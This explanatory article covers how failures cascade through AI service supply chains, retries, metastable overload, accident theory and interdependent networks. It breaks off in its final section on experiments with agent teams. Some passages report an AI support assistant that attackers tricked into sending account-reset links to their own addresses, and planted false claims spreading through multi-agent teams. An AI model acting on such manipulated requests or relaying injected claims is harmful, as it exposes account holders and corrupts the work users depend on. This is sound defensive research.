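# How failures spread in networked AI services and tightly coupled human-machine systems

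## What the three kinds of system are and how their failures spread

A cascading failure is a breakdown that begins in one part of a system and spreads because other parts depend on it. Engineers have long studied such failures in power grids, chemical plants, road networks and computer networks. AI systems can fail this way too, because companies usually connect an AI model to databases, other companies' software, machines and employees, and a fault can spread through any of these connections.

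How far a failure spreads depends a good deal on the form the AI takes. An embodied robot, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, senses and acts through a body in one physical place. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish such systems from "virtual" AI by their capacity to learn from the physical world and act in it. The important difference for safety is the feedback that comes with a body. A robot's movements change its surroundings, which changes what its sensors pick up. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that the physics of this loop can enlarge an error before anything corrects it. For example, a vision model that mistakes a glass door for open space is harmless on a laptop, but it could steer a moving robot into the door.

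A networked AI service is AI that runs in data centres and is used over a network by many products and organisations. The translation button in a messaging app usually relies on one. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes the commercial arrangement, "AI as a service", in which an application developer sends inputs to someone else's model and gets back predictions or text, often without being able to see how the model produced them.

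In a human-machine system, people and machines work together so closely that the outcome depends on how they respond to each other. One example is a driver and a car that holds its own lane and speed. The car reacts faster than the driver but misses things the driver notices, so a safe journey depends on both, including on what the driver believes the car will do.

People build networked services and human-machine systems because they offer things that a stand-alone robot cannot. A vacuum cleaner without a network connection cleans one home, and its maker learns nothing from its mistakes. A single model in a data centre can answer many thousands of customers at once. Its provider can replace it overnight in every product that uses it, without anyone installing anything. The provider can also pool data from all those products and find faults too rare for any one customer to notice. A human-machine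 system combines the speed of software with human judgement. For example, software sorts millions of card payments in milliseconds, and a fraud analyst decides the few doubtful ones. But the links that provide these benefits can also spread harm, as when an update delivers a fault to every customer overnight.

These kinds of system can overlap. Feng and colleagues divide an embodied AI system into four layers. Sensors and motors are at the bottom, followed by operating software, then the algorithms for perception and decision-making, and finally a cloud layer that gives a whole fleet updates and access to shared models and data. A robot with a cloud layer is also part of a networked service, and it may depend on other infrastructure too. For example, a blackout in San Francisco left some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road.

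### A refund request and the components behind it

Suppose a customer's parcel has not arrived and she asks for a refund in a retailer's app. The app first sends her to a login service, run by a specialist firm, which confirms who she is and issues a token, a digital pass that other programs will accept. The app then adds the retailer's refund policy to her message and forwards both to a model provider, which runs its model on machines it rents in a cloud company's data centre. The model queries the retailer's own database for the order record, then drafts a reply and proposes a refund. Because the sum is above a set limit, an employee has to approve the refund.

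This division of labour is common. In Neumann and Singh's example of a customer-service chatbot, one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and company knowledge.

Each of the six stops on the way (app, login service, model provider, data centre, database, employee) is a component, a part of the system that can fail on its own. Where one component ends and the next begins depends on how much of the system the observer can see. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees a single component, while someone with internal access sees a model, several filters, a review queue and a set of customer settings. There are more parts below that level. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects of the sort that AI systems run on. The projects declared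 4,664 direct dependencies on other software packages, and the total came to 11,508 once those packages' own dependencies were included.

A dependency is a link through which one component needs another to work. Most dependencies have a direction. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call the organisation that supplies an input "upstream" and the one that receives it "downstream". Their map of AI organisations, drawn from public documents, has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links, which include partnerships and investments as well as supplies. One entry records that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business, so a single model had two upstream companies. A dependency exists even if it never leads to an accident. In *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, a 2025 review of engineering research, Zhao, Cai and colleagues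 distinguish dependence from a cascade, which occurs only if the dependence sets off a chain of failures. One component's failure may only slow another down.

Whether a failure spreads depends partly on tight coupling, a central idea in the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. A link is tightly coupled when it has so little slack or delay that a failure on one side reaches the other before anyone can step in. The link between the app and the model provider is tightly coupled because the customer is waiting and the app needs an answer within seconds. If the retailer queued refund requests and processed them the next morning, an hour's outage at the provider would do her no harm.

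A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed component causes others to fail. The standard engineering account, Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, begins with an example of two groups of servers. Group A handles 1,000 requests a second. When group B fails, its traffic moves to A, which then receives 1,200 requests a second, more than it can process. A's servers run out of memory or processing time and begin to crash, so A completes far fewer than 1,000 requests a second. The software that distributes traffic then sends the excess to other groups, and the overload can bring down an entire service within a couple of minutes.

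Retries make overload worse. Suppose a server can take 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the programs that sent them try again one second later, along with the next 10,100 requests. The load is now 10,200, so 200 requests fail. A second later the load is 10,300, and it keeps growing even though new requests arrive at the same rate. The service may also stay down after demand falls. In another of Google's examples, a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second collapses at 11,000 and stays down at 9,000, because only a fraction of its servers are healthy at any moment and they receive the full load. If one server in ten is working, operators have to cut traffic to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can restart.

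Common-cause failure can look like a cascade from outside. Several components fail because they share a supplier, a model, an update or some other cause, not because one makes the next fail. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. If the retailer contracts with two chatbot vendors for safety and both rent the same model from the same provider, the two services still share a single point of failure. Cutting the link between two components can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help components that share a cause, which need different suppliers.

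A fallback is what a system switches to when a component fails. The app might use a smaller model, show a web form or pass the customer to an employee. Under overload, Google recommends giving lower-quality answers that take less computation, such as by searching only part of the data. It also warns that code which rarely runs often doesn't work when it is needed. A fallback can also move the problem elsewhere. If the chatbot goes down and every customer telephones instead, the calls can overload the employees, as happened to server group A.

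Containment is design that stops a failure from spreading beyond a chosen boundary. One of Google's measures is to limit how often a server process may retry requests, say to 60 times a minute. After that, the process lets requests fail, which loses some of them but can keep the service running. The physical industries that Zhao and colleagues review use safety barriers and safe distances for the same purpose. For the refund, containment could be a token that gives access only to this customer's records, or the limit above which the employee must approve.

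### Six ways a failure can travel

Failures can pass through the refund system, and others like it, in at least six ways:

- Lost service: a component stops responding, and whatever needs it at that moment stops too, so that a login outage puts a perfectly healthy model out of reach.
- Shifted load: work from a failed component moves to the ones still running and overloads them.
- A bad update: a faulty change reaches every user of a component at about the same time.
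- Wrong content: a component keeps running but passes on false or harmful output, and the next component acts on it.
- Misused access: someone uses the permissions that one component holds to get into another.
- Human reliance: people accept a machine's output without checking it, or can no longer do the work when the machine stops.

People notice some of these much sooner than others. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) separates failures of the machinery around a model, which produce error messages within seconds, from drift in the model's own outputs, which it says typically takes 24 to 168 hours to detect. Wrong content can therefore circulate for days in fluent sentences, whereas lost service is obvious. Tangermann (2026) recalls in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that support chatbots have invented company policies and that lawsuits followed. Updates can also be hard to catch.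 Developers build memory, prompts, skills and tools around a model, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes changes to these that are safe one at a time and unsafe only when a later task activates them together. Testers who approved each change as it arrived may never have run the combination.

The clearest large case so far involves misused access. In August 2025 attackers obtained tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams made by the company Salesloft. Many of Salesloft's customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data, without needing a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google counted more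 than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. This was a common-cause failure, because the victims were exposed through a shared supplier and not through one another. It could also have become a cascade, because the attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems.

### What to expect of each kind

Based on these descriptions, the three kinds of system should differ in the ways listed below. These are expectations to be checked against outage records, accident reports and experiments.

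| | Reach of one failure | Speed of spread | Who can stop it | What an inspector can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied robot | People and objects near one machine | As fast as the machine moves, and rarely further | Anyone close enough to stop or unplug it | The machine, its logs and the scene |
| Networked AI service | Every product that uses the service | Seconds to minutes for an outage; wrong content may spread for days unnoticed | The provider; customers can only disconnect | For each owner, its own part; for outsiders, mostly the outputs |
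| Human-machine system | Whatever the person and machine jointly control | As fast as the machine acts and the person goes along with it | The person, given time and attention | The machine's records; the person's attention and reasoning only indirectly |

The robot's row is probably the least certain, because it describes a robot working on its own. Robots that share a cloud layer may behave more like the systems in the row below. The entry for the person in a human-machine system is also doubtful, because someone who relies on a machine may have difficulty stopping it.

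### When every component passes its own check

The last column of the table raises a problem of oversight, because the usual way to make a large system safe is to test its parts, and a system can fail even when every part has passed. Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical but plausible example. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental-health chatbot. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and the model writes a response suited to a crisis. A moment of stress leads to a formal report on file. Yet the database returned the right messages, the model replied suitably to what it received, and the classifier may have performed within its advertised accuracy. An audit of the model alone would find nothing wrong. An audit of the finished chatbot might catch the false alarm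 but could not easily trace it, because the components belong to different organisations and each can normally see only its own. Publishing the model's weights would not help much, because the surrounding software would stay closed.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the same point formally: two agents (AI models that take series of actions with tools) may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities. Suppose one agent can change the email address on a customer's account and another can send a password-reset link to whatever address is on file. Together they can take over an account, though neither can do so alone. A diagram that shows only which single capability leads to which other will miss this, because the takeover requires both at once. The proof rules out any general guarantee that safe parts make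 a safe whole, but it does not measure how often safe parts combine into an unsafe one.

A similar failure happened at Instagram in 2026. Its owner, Meta, introduced an AI support assistant in March and said it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). From about 17 April, attackers asked the assistant to send reset links for other people's accounts to their own addresses, and it did. Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reports that the company notified at least 20,225 people. In its legal notice, Meta maintained that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path, which failed to compare the address supplied with the one on the account.

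Strictly, one component was defective, and a good enough test of that code path would have found the bug. But a test of the AI tool, the new and conspicuous part, could have found no fault, because the danger lay in what the tool passed to a check that did not work. As the single owner, Meta was able to respond by itself. It switched off the assistant, cancelled the reset links and began reviewing similar recovery routes across its platforms. The retailer in the refund example could do this only for its own app, database and staff. It would have to ask three other companies to act on the login service, the model and the data centre.

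## What accident theory and cascade models predict

Charles Perrow wrote about accidents that no test or precaution would have prevented, unlike the Instagram takeovers, where a better test would have caught the flaw. His theory began with a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and he set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Engineers and physicists have studied the same problem mathematically, calculating how much downtime dependencies add and how far a failure can spread through a network.

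### Accidents that follow from a system's structure

Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. On an assembly line, the interactions are mostly linear. Each station affects the next, and a worker can usually see where the trouble began. In a nuclear plant, the interactions are complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways no designer expected and no operator can follow at the time. A university also has complex interactions, but its parts are loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out a mistake in one department.

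In Perrow's view, the dangerous systems are those that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Faulty parts, poor procedures and simple mistakes cause small failures in any large system. If there are enough interactions, two or more of these failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. Operators then tend to respond as if the problem were a familiar one, which can make matters worse, and tight coupling leaves them no time to discover the error. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because it follows from the structure of the system, not because it happens often. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

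People often use the term "normal accident" more broadly than Perrow does. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defined it as an accident in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but an unexpected interaction of two or more failures still sets off a cascade. He excluded Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the Fukushima meltdown because their managers had not played it safe. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. The Instagram case probably falls outside the definition too, since a single missing comparison of two email addresses explains most of it.

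Perrow's remedy was to split a system into loosely linked modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. If designers could not do this and a failure could be catastrophic, he thought society should abandon the technology, as he recommended for existing nuclear power plants. He also favored modules because engineers can test them one at a time, but that advantage depends on how much passes between them. The company chatbot turned a stressful moment into a formal report even though it was modular and its modules worked more or less as intended.

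### Organisations that rarely fail, and Leveson's objection

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow's pessimism by looking for organisations that did dangerous work and hardly ever had a disaster. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power operations, and called them high-reliability organisations. Such organisations cannot learn by trial and error because, according to a recollection in *Organizing for Reliability*, the first error may leave no chance for another trial.

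Karl Weick and colleagues later described five habits that these organisations share. Staff treat small anomalies as symptoms of something larger, and they distrust simple explanations. They watch day-to-day operations closely and practise containing errors as well as preventing them. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. On this view, an organisation with these habits can run a complex, tightly coupled system without the accidents Perrow considered inevitable.

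Counting accidents did not settle the dispute, because each plane crash could support Perrow and the long decline in crashes could support his critics. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that both sides had started from bad definitions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow's classification does not match the accident record. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. He placed manufacturing at the safe end, although oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

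Leveson and her colleagues gave two reasons for the mismatch. Perrow compared how likely accidents were without considering what kinds of accident were possible. A teddy-bear factory, for example, can have complicated machinery but nothing that could explode. He also gave each industry a single rating, although designs within an industry differ. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred some ratings from accident rates, which would make his argument partly circular.

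On this account, the high-reliability researchers made the same mistake while arguing the opposite view. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors with few, carefully controlled handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes harm. The researchers also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews had the slack to delay or divert a flight. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether good habits can make up for tight coupling. A later paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), concluded that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

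Leveson and colleagues accepted that complexity and coupling make systems harder to control, but they objected to treating either as unavoidable. Engineers usually choose how tightly to couple a design, although looser designs, such as one that queues refunds overnight, are often less efficient.

### Applying the theory to AI

Several authors have applied these ideas to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Matthijs Maas's argument that even narrow AI applications are prone to normal accidents, because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, their designers have goals besides safety, and competition encourages developers to hurry. Remedies that follow from this argument include keeping AI out of some socially important functions and limiting its autonomy or the speed at which it interacts with other systems. Limiting the speed would loosen the coupling by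 giving people time to step in.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes another dilemma from the same theory. Centralising an organisation makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralising does the reverse. Networked AI services may involve a similar trade-off. A retailer that buys everything from one provider has fewer interfaces to understand, but its whole refund process can stop at once. If it spreads the work over several providers, one outage will do less damage, but there are more places where one component can mishandle another's output.

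AI researchers have also drawn on the high-reliability tradition. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation, because powerful technology magnifies both design errors and human failures. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also looks to such organisations for positive lessons but leaves open how to apply them. One difficulty is that the original studies were of crews and control-room staff who could see much of the system and talk to one another. The employee who approves refunds cannot see the model provider's logs and has no authority over its engineers, so there may be no expert within reach to take over the decision.

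These applications rely on analogy rather than measured accident rates. Leveson's criticism also applies to them, because "AI" is an even broader category than "manufacturing". The same model can be used in a tightly coupled payment system and a loosely coupled tool for drafting reports. Classifying each link therefore makes more sense than asking whether AI as such is prone to normal accidents.

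### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose a refund needs the retailer's app, login service, model provider, data centre and order database, and each is up 99.9% of the time. Each is then down for about 9 hours a year (0.1% of 8,760 hours). If the five fail independently, they are all up for 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of the time, which leaves roughly 44 hours of downtime a year. The customer sees about five times as much downtime as any one supplier promised, even though every supplier kept its promise of 99.9%.

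Shared causes slightly lower this sum, because two components that fail together produce one outage instead of two. For the same reason, *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), a guide to Google's practice, counts a dependency only once, even if it appears in several places. If the login service and the model provider rent space in the same data centre, the data centre's outages count once.

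Google aims to keep most of its services up 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. In the guide's worked example, a service has five critical dependencies, each up 99.999% of the time. Their outages use 26 of the 53 minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. Engineers expect one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, so they have about 17 minutes to detect and end each one. Monitoring takes two of those minutes and the engineer on call needs another five to start work, leaving ten for the repair. An overload can spread through an entire service in a couple of minutes, possibly before the engineer has started work, so Treynor and colleagues advise automating the switch to a fallback.

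A second supplier protects against outages, but much less so if both suppliers can fail from the same cause. Suppose the retailer signs up two model providers, each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and its app switches between them instantly. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for 1% of 1% of the year, or about 53 minutes. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a cloud company that both rent from, that cause alone takes both down for nearly 9 hours a year. Their other outages overlap by chance for another 43 minutes, bringing the total to about 9.5 hours.

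In general, if each provider is down for a fraction *q* of the time and a share *s* of that downtime is common to both, they are down together for about *sq* + ((1 − *s*)*q*)². The first term soon dominates:

| Share of each provider's downtime that is common to both | Time both are down per year |
|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |

A second provider is still worth having when a tenth of the downtime is shared, because it cuts downtime from 88 hours to 9.5. But even a 1% share doubles the joint downtime expected from independent failures, and a customer is unlikely to know the true figure. Treynor and colleagues make a similar point about stored data. Three copies, each available 99.9% of the time, would in theory give 99.9999999% availability, but in practice the correlation between failures is never zero. They also suggest that two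 different systems in nearby places may be safer than the same system in two distant ones, presumably because copies of one system share its bugs.

Backups can also change how people behave. The space shuttle Challenger's booster rocket had a primary rubber seal, called an O-ring, and a secondary one as a backup. Leveson and colleagues write that confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. But the two seals were not independent, because the failure of the primary led to the failure of the secondary.

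### Retry storms

The calculations above treat every component as either up or down, but many cascades begin with a component that is only slow. In one of Google's examples, a service receives 1,000 requests a second and has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. A request normally takes a tenth of a second, so only about 100 threads are busy. Then part of a database becomes unreachable and 5% of requests never finish. If the service waits 100 seconds before giving up on a request, those 50 requests a second would need 5,000 threads. The stuck requests occupy most of the threads, so about 80% of all requests fail, although the fault directly affected only 5%. A shorter time limit would prevent most of these failures.

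Retries multiply through layers. Suppose that a program in a customer's browser, the server it talks to and a second server behind that one each make up to four attempts at a failed request. If the database behind the second server is down, each attempt by the browser can lead to four by the first server, and each of those can lead to four by the second. One tap by the customer can then send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. An AI agent that also makes up to four attempts at each failed tool call could add a fourth layer and raise the maximum to 256.

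Retries multiply requests most when the database is already failing most often. If half of all attempts fail at random, one tap causes only about two database requests on average. At a failure rate of 90% the average is about ten, and when every attempt fails it is 64. Each programmer may have considered four attempts modest, and the added load would be modest in a test of one layer. Google advises engineers to retry at only one level, and to have an overloaded server return a distinct error so that the layers above stop retrying.

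### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system down after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this kind of breakdown metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs et al., 2025) simulates the simplest case, which needs only one server. The server can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds tries again, up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5, which the server had handled before. Ten minutes later, the queue is still full and the server is doing almost no useful work.

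Retries keep the queue from emptying. With about 100 requests waiting, a new one takes some 10 seconds to reach the front, a second longer than its sender will wait. The server therefore spends its time on requests whose senders have given up, while their retries join the back of the queue. When Alvaro and colleagues cut the load to 8 requests a second, the queue soon emptied. Without retries, it would have emptied at the original load too, because a basic queue with spare capacity always empties eventually.

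Operators often save money by running their systems in what *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a vulnerable state, in which the system works until something disturbs it. The paper gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Whether a system gets stuck after a disturbance depends on how vulnerable it was and on how large and how long the disturbance is.

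Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out whether metastable failures happen outside simulations. They identified 22 at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs accounted for around 45% of the triggers, and load spikes occurred in about 35% of the incidents. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. The sample contains only failures serious enough for a public report, and the researchers had to use judgement where reports were vague. It still shows that metastable failures cause severe outages at well-run companies.

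Fixing the trigger is often not enough. Bronson and colleagues, quoted in a 2021 post by the engineer Marc Brooker, consider the root cause to be the feedback loop that sustains the failure. Brooker notes that many triggers can lead to the same stuck state, so breaking the loop prevents more outages than removing any single trigger. In more than half of Huang's cases, operators recovered by shedding load, for example by rejecting some requests.

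More recently, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) have located the fault in how components fit together. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* describes loops of components, each of which is stabilising by itself. A client retries to complete its request, for example, and a server works through its queue to clear it. After a shock, each component's recovery disturbs the other. The loop does no harm until work is handled in an order that lets these disturbances outweigh the recovery, so they treat scheduling as the thing to repair. In their model, having clients wait longer after each failed attempt prevents the failure but slows replies. They prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, which can prevent the failure without slowing replies.

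Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found metastable failures without the usual signs of overload. At a large gaming platform, the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell because the software managing them reacted to its own corrections. An alarm triggered only by slow replies could miss this. AI services that adjust their own capacity, or agents that correct each other's work, may contain similar feedback loops, although the study did not include these systems.

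### Networks that depend on each other

Physicists have studied cascades in much larger networks, with thousands of nodes. The best-known model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They had in mind a power grid and the communication network that controls it. The network's computers need electricity from the power stations, which need instructions from the computers.

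The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Links within each network are random. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and each depends on the other. To keep working, a node needs a working partner and a connection to the largest cluster in its own network. The cascade begins when some nodes in A fail at random. Their partners in B fail, which cuts other nodes in B off from the largest cluster. Those nodes and their partners in A then fail too, and the process continues back and forth until no more nodes fail.

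Two short equations bring out the difference between one network and two. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per node and *S* the fraction still working at the end. For random networks with equal *k*:

- One network alone: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))
- Two interdependent networks: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. In the second case the chance is squared, because a node and its partner both need such a link. A single network can shrink gradually, because even a small cluster can hold together. When the chance is squared, a small cluster cannot hold together, so the system drops from a sizeable working cluster to practically nothing.

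A single network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a large working cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed. Two interdependent networks of this kind collapse after losing about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost none. The threshold is *pk* = 1 for a single network and about 2.46 for the pair, where *p* is the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure and *k* is the average number of links per node. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) identifies the same contrast between the gradual breakdown of isolated networks and the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

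Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with many links, no longer protect a network from random failures when it and another network depend on each other. A single network with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes withstands random failures well, because they seldom hit a hub. In an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails as soon as that node is cut off. Among interdependent networks with the same average number of links per node, those with more unevenly distributed links were more fragile.

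It is tempting to apply these thresholds to AI services, but several assumptions stand in the way:

- **Direction:** dependence in the model runs both ways. The retailer needs the model provider, but the provider will survive without the retailer.
- **Number of partners:** each node has exactly one partner. In reality one provider supplies thousands of customers, and a customer may have a second provider or a web form to fall back on.
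- **Connection:** a node fails once it loses touch with the main cluster. A shop does not close because its supplier has stopped dealing with other shops.
- **Random damage:** the first failures and the pairings are random, whereas a bad update reaches every user of the same software.
- **Time and load:** nodes either work or fail. They do not slow down, overload each other or give an operator time to disconnect them.

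The result depends on the model's assumptions. Later variants, such as the one in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017), allow a node to have several suppliers. That paper cites a finding by Parshani, Buldyrev and colleagues that weaker coupling between two networks makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt. So the 39% figure means little for a real service, but the reason for the sudden collapse may still apply wherever two systems need each other to recover. Errors that AI agents pass to one another may also have a threshold, but finding it would require a separate model and experiments.

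### What the models leave unknown

The models are most useful for comparing designs before anything goes wrong. With only a diagram and a list of settings, an engineer can find the data centre that both providers depend on, or the three layers that all retry. The method of Alvaro and colleagues shows in milliseconds which settings could leave a server stuck, whereas a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run. In their experience, a model of three servers or fewer reproduces many of the problems seen in practice. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such models together with more detailed simulators and emulators.

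The theory alone cannot predict how often a dangerous design will fail, because the failure rates have to come from outside it. In the example, the two providers are down together for either 53 minutes or 9.5 hours a year, depending on the share of common downtime, which is an input to the formula. Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust their model to simulation data before its recovery times were accurate. Chance also matters near a threshold. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, just past the point of collapse. Some pairs collapsed and others survived, even though they had the same average structure and the same amount of initial damage.

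Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* gives two reasons it is hard to test. An accident-free record never rules out a future normal accident, and an analyst can often make a given accident count as normal or not by changing where the system's boundary is drawn. The second problem is serious for AI services, because an outsider may see one component where an insider sees a dozen. Estimates of how often these services fail, and how far the failures spread, therefore have to come from experiments and records of real outages.

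## Experiments on errors passed between AI agents

The parts in the network models above either work or fail, but an AI agent that has picked up a false statement keeps working and passes the statement along in its own words. Researchers can study this directly because agents in a team communicate mostly through written messages, which are easy to record, alter and replay. In most of the experiments, researchers plant one mistake and follow it from agent to agent.

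### One false claim in six agent teams

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built teams of three or four agents using six common software frameworks. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents formed a chain, each working from the output of earlier agents. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a coordinator exchanged messages with several workers. In AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent read the whole conversation. The researchers planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the notice's claim if it repeated the claim as true or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it.

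In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% had. The teams included agents assigned to review the others' work, but they usually failed to catch the claim.

In the two teams with a hub, how far a claim spread depended heavily on where it was planted. In LangGraph, a claim planted in the hub spread to 100% of the team, while one planted in a worker spread to 9.7%. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. Workers in these teams reach each other only through the hub, so the hub can filter out a worker's mistake before it reaches the others, but it sends its own mistakes to every worker.

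In the tests with 100% results, the claim had some authority because it was in an agent's standing instructions. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the finished work. A plainly worded claim did so in fewer than 12% of runs in most combinations of framework and task, and in 47% in the worst one. A claim worded to look like a legitimate part of the job succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same layout, so layout alone does not explain how far a claim spreads.

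Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. A team that received a correction at the second step had produced one round of contaminated work, compared with nearly four for a team that received it at the sixth. These figures measure how much work there was to undo, but they do not directly show that agents resist correction.

### The condition for growth

To explain the spread, Xie and colleagues adapt a model of the kind used for epidemics. It needs four quantities:

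- *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim after round *t*.
- *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 if it does not. Together these numbers form the matrix *A*.
- β is the probability that a message from an agent holding the claim makes its reader adopt it.
- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.

The chance that agent *i* holds the claim after the next round is then

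*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*aᵢⱼsⱼ*(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers an agent that did not hold it and picked it up. The product over all the other agents is the chance that none of their messages caused the agent to pick up the claim, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one did.

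Early on, every *sᵢ* is small. The factor (1 − *sᵢ*) is then close to 1, and the expression in square brackets is close to a simple sum:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)*sᵢ*(*t*) + β Σⱼ *aᵢⱼsⱼ*(*t*)

Repeated multiplication by *A* eventually enlarges the pattern of adoption by a constant factor each time. This factor is the spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*), and it depends only on who reads whom. The whole pattern therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. The claim spreads if this is more than 1, which is the condition

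βρ(*A*) > δ

Suppose β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. If five agents all read each other, each has four sources, so ρ = 4 and βρ = 0.4. This exceeds δ by 0.1, so the error grows by 10% a round. A team with one hub and four workers has ρ = 2. If the hub is twice as likely as each worker to hold the claim, multiplying by *A* doubles every value, because the hub adds up four workers' values and each worker reads the hub's value, which is twice its own. Then βρ = 0.2, and the error shrinks by 10% a round. After ten rounds, a 1% chance of holding the claim has become about 2.6% in the first team and 0.35% in the second. The hub team loses this advantage if it is large enough, because its ρ is the square root of the number of workers. With 16 workers, it also has ρ = 4.

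In a one-way chain, no message ever comes back to an agent that influenced it, and ρ = 0. The condition then says that every error dies out, whatever the value of β. This is wrong, as the researchers' own measurements make clear. They gave teams of five agents a meaningless codeword, counted how many repeated it over five rounds, and fitted β and δ to the results:

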